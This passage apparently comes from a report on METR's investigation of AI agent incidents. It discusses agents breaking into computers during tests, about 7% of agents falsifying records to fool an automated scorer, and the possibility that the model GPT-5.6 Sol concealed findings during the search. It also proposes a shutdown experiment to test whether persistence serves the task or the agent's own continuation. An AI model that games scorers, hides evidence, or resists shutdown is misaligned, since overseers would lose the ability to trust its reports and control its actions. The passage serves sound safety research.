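None of these accounts describes an agent that hid stolen computers and kept them after its task had ended, an agent that moved its own weights to a computer it had obtained for itself, or copies that kept returning after determined attempts to remove them. Any of these would have been much stronger evidence than further break-ins during tests.

The incidents would also have been stronger evidence if they had shown that agents would hide from people, and not only from an automated scorer. About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had falsified part of those records. The examples METR found were small experiments aimed at the scorer, and signs of intent to deceive people were rare and weak. However, METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for this search too, and can't rule out that Sol missed or concealed something.

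An experiment could help distinguish persistence for the sake of a task from persistence for its own sake. Researchers could put the same model in a sealed copy of the July environment, let it pass its test, and tell it they were about to shut it down. If it then gave up its passwords and stopped, the task would explain most of what it did in July. If it hid copies or tried to keep its access, finishing the task could not be the reason. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so METR could not ask it even simple questions.
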